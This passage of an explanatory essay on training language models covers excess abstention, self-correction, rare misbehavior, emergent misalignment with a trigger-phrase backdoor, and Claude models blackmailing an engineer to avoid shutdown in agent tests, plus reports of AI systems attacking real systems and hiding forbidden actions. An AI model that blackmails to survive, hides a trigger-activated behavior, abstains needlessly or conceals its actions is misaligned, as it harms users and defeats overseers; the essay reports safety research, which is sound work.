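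Online training for honesty can also make a model abstain too often. When Wei and colleagues replaced their judge model with a simple rule-based checker, the trained model abstained on nearly everything and gave almost no correct answers. *KARL* describes training that quickly converged to abstaining on every question. The reward has to give credit for correct answers in unfamiliar wording, or the model learns that answering is never rewarded.

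### Recovering from its own mistakes

Writers remove their errors from most text before publishing it, so a pretrained model has seen only a small share of the corrections that writers make. It has also seen none of its own future mistakes.

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect on competition mathematics. Gemini 1.5 Flash solved each problem and then tried to improve its solution, without learning whether the first attempt was right. The last two columns give the share of all problems on which the second attempt changed the outcome:

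| Training | First attempt correct | Second attempt correct | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| SFT on fixed corrections | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Online training (SCoRe) | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

The model itself had generated the fixed corrections before training. SFT on them mainly taught it to stop changing correct answers to wrong ones, and it still corrected only about 11% of its wrong answers. Kumar and colleagues traced part of the problem to a mismatch that grew during training, as the model became better at correcting a fixed set of the original model's attempts but worse at correcting its own new attempts. It could also settle into a single habit, such as leaving its first answer almost unchanged.

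Their online method, SCoRe, has two stages. Stage one trains the model's second attempt while a KL penalty keeps its first attempt close to the original model's, so that there are still realistic mistakes to correct. Stage two trains both attempts and gives a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one. SCoRe fixed only about 15% of wrong first attempts. Most of its advantage over SFT came from making better first attempts and changing fewer right answers to wrong ones.

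A language model can be able to correct errors without routinely doing so. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), Tsui placed the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own partial answer. On average, fourteen open models without reasoning training failed to fix their own errors in 64.5% of the cases where they could fix the same error in a user's message. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced these failures by 89.3%. Pretraining had apparently supplied the skill, which supports a limited version of the immunity claim. Tsui suggests that the models didn't routinely use it because human demonstrations rarely contain a mistake followed by its correction, whereas reinforcement learning rewards a model for recovering from mistakes by any method.

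Recovery matters more for agents, which act in an environment over many steps. An agent that buys the wrong item can't just rewrite its answer, and its later steps start from the consequences of the error. *Agent-R* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds training examples from the agent's own failures. The agent identifies the first step it can recognize as wrong in a failed attempt, and the method joins the attempt at that point to a successful path from the same situation. The method repeats this process as the agent improves, because a better agent makes different errors and notices them sooner. *Agent-R* beat the baseline methods by an average of 5.59 points across three simulated environments.

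The corrected paths in *Agent-R* are partly artificial, since the agent didn't recover by itself in the original attempt. The method takes from the agent its mistake and the point at which it can notice that mistake. This is close to the classical remedy for compounding errors, in which an expert labels the situations that the learner reaches. A developer could let a stronger model write the correction, as long as the correction starts from the weaker model's own error.

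### Misbehavior too rare to sample

Training on a model's own samples can correct only what the samples contain. Suppose a model misbehaves in one response out of a million. The chance of seeing this at least once in 100,000 independent samples is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{100{,}000}\approx 9.5\%$$

A developer needs about three million samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a misbehaviour that occurs once in a million responses. At that rate, a service that writes 100 million responses a day would produce about 100 cases daily. Finding no cases in 100,000 samples rules out only rates above about 1 in 33,000, at 95% confidence.

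Finding one case also does little to remove the behavior. Suppose a bad response has probability $p$ and earns a reward of 0, while every other response earns 1. The gradient of the average reward with respect to the bad response's logit is $-p(1-p)$. When $p$ is one in a million, this gradient is about 250,000 times smaller than when $p$ is one in two, so ordinary online training barely affects the response even with unlimited sampling.

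A DPO pair with the bad response as the dispreferred one doesn't have this weakness. Its push on the model depends on how far the probabilities of the two responses have moved from the reference model's, not on how large they are, so it starts at the same strength however rare the bad response is. Off-policy examples can therefore cover responses that sampling from the model misses.

Someone still has to think of the misbehavior before writing an example of it. The example should probably also resemble what this model would do, because Zhou and colleagues found that the dispreferred response matters most when the model could plausibly write it. They studied ordinary chat, so it's uncertain how far the finding applies to very rare behavior.

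A developer can often do better by supplying the prompt and letting the model write the response, which keeps the responses on-policy. Misbehavior at an average rate of one in a million might occur half the time on one prompt in 500,000. If the developer can guess what kind of prompt that is, ten samples have a 99.9% chance of showing the misbehavior. This method doesn't help when the behavior is equally rare on every prompt, or when nobody thinks to try the trigger.

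### Narrow training with broad effects

Nobody can write an example for every situation, so a fixed dataset must also change behavior in situations it doesn't show, and sometimes the change is alarming. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which an assistant inserted security flaws without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The original model gave no such answers.

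The apparent intention seems to have mattered more than the code. Training on the same kind of insecure code didn't have this effect when the users in the training data asked for it for a computer security class. The effect is an example of version (b) of the immunity claim, except that the shared features carried a harmful lesson to new situations. Broad pretraining probably made this easier by giving the model a general idea of a malicious assistant, which the code could evoke.

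In the same paper, Betley and colleagues trained another version to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a particular trigger phrase. It gave misaligned answers about half the time with the trigger and less than 0.1% of the time without it, so a developer who sampled only ordinary prompts could easily have judged it safe.

A smaller experiment found that good behavior can spread in a similar way. Researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama on GPT-4o's answers to about 6,000 medical ethics questions. The answers followed four standard ethical principles. On questions about environmental policy, the model's alignment rating then rose from 77.6 to 82.4 out of 100, and its coherence rating rose from 81.8 to 84.9. GPT-4o also gave the ratings, so it may have favored answers that resembled its own.

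The same researchers trained the Llama on answers to 6,000 everyday prompts, using either the original answers, from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or answers the Llama had written itself. They tested both versions on questions from the emergent misalignment experiments. Training on its own answers slightly raised the Llama's alignment and coherence ratings. Training on the other models' answers left alignment about the same but clearly reduced coherence, and the Llama sometimes restarted an answer halfway through. When the researchers mixed the two sets of answers, both ratings rose steadily with the share of the Llama's own answers, but coherence exceeded its original level only when that share was more than half.

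This suggests that ordinary off-policy text is more likely to harm a small model's competence than to make it malicious. All the training data here were benign, so this doesn't show whether bad behavior spreads further when the model wrote the bad examples itself.

### Ethical advice and test-like cases

Anthropic ran into both problems with its Claude 4 model. In fictional scenarios where the model acted as an autonomous agent, it sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that gaps in safety training were largely responsible. Most of that training consisted of chat conversations without tools, so the model's samples were unlikely to reveal how it would act as an agent.

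Kutasov and colleagues think that in these unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including how AI systems behave in science fiction. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. If this explanation is right, the misbehavior came from the broad corpus, contrary to the immunity claim.

They first trained the model on scenarios much like those in the test, using only responses in which the assistant resisted the temptation. The table shows the average rate of misbehavior in three kinds of scenario: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

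| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, generic good responses | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, responses that explain the ethics | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

To get the better responses, the researchers gave Claude extra instructions about ethics, then removed those instructions before training. The generic responses were closer to what the model would write by itself and showed equally correct behavior, but training on them worked much less well. For this purpose, the reasoning in the responses mattered more than keeping them on-policy.

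The advice data look quite different from the test. A user faces a dilemma, such as whether to reach a reasonable goal by getting around oversight, and the assistant only gives advice. Claude wrote each response, then rewrote it using the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. Without the rewriting, misbehavior was 19%, barely below the starting level.

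In an automated audit for many other kinds of misbehavior, the model trained on test-like scenarios misbehaved no less than before, but the model trained on advice did better. Similarly, the released model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on test-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on them. Training on test-like scenarios can therefore leave a developer worse off, because the test no longer reveals a problem that mostly remains.

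Training on documents also improved behaviour in situations far from those the documents described. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on synthetic texts about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably, none of which dealt specifically with blackmail. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and in a separate experiment the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. Turning the same documents into chat conversations taught the constitution less effectively. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a model has already been trained to absorb facts from documents, while a conversation about unfamiliar facts may teach it that the assistant makes things up. That would be the same effect that Gekhman and colleagues found with unknown facts.

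Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a specification of good behavior, after pretraining and before fine-tuning on examples. Models given the same fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents described. So what a model learned earlier does affect how it generalizes from fixed examples, consistent with version (b). But general pretraining hadn't provided the useful preparation here, which came from documents written for the purpose.

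Kutasov and colleagues say they worked mainly with Anthropic's small and medium-sized models and don't fully understand why documents work better than conversations. They also say they can't rule out harmful behavior in situations their tests don't cover.

### How far the fixes carry over

Other work has found that training against known failures can generalize well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods against ten failures, including deception and sycophancy. The agents could measure progress on public benchmarks. Their best methods also reduced the failures on a benchmark they hadn't used, in audits over several turns of conversation, and in models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to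 eight hours each.

Someone had already described and built a test for each of these failures. The result is good evidence that a fix for deception can reduce deception elsewhere, but it doesn't show that the fix prevents a different kind of misbehavior that no one has thought to measure.

Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, was less optimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems directed cyberattacks at real people and systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. The update came seven months after Anthropic published *Teaching Claude Why*, whose methods had by then been part of Claude's training for several model generations.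 The two accounts are compatible, since training on advice and documents can generalize better than training on test-like examples and still leave many situations uncovered.

Lindsey also worries that reading a model's output will catch fewer problems as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The team is therefore working on methods that inspect a model's internal activity. On-policy training also depends on reading outputs, because a judge can penalize only the misbehavior it recognizes in a sample.
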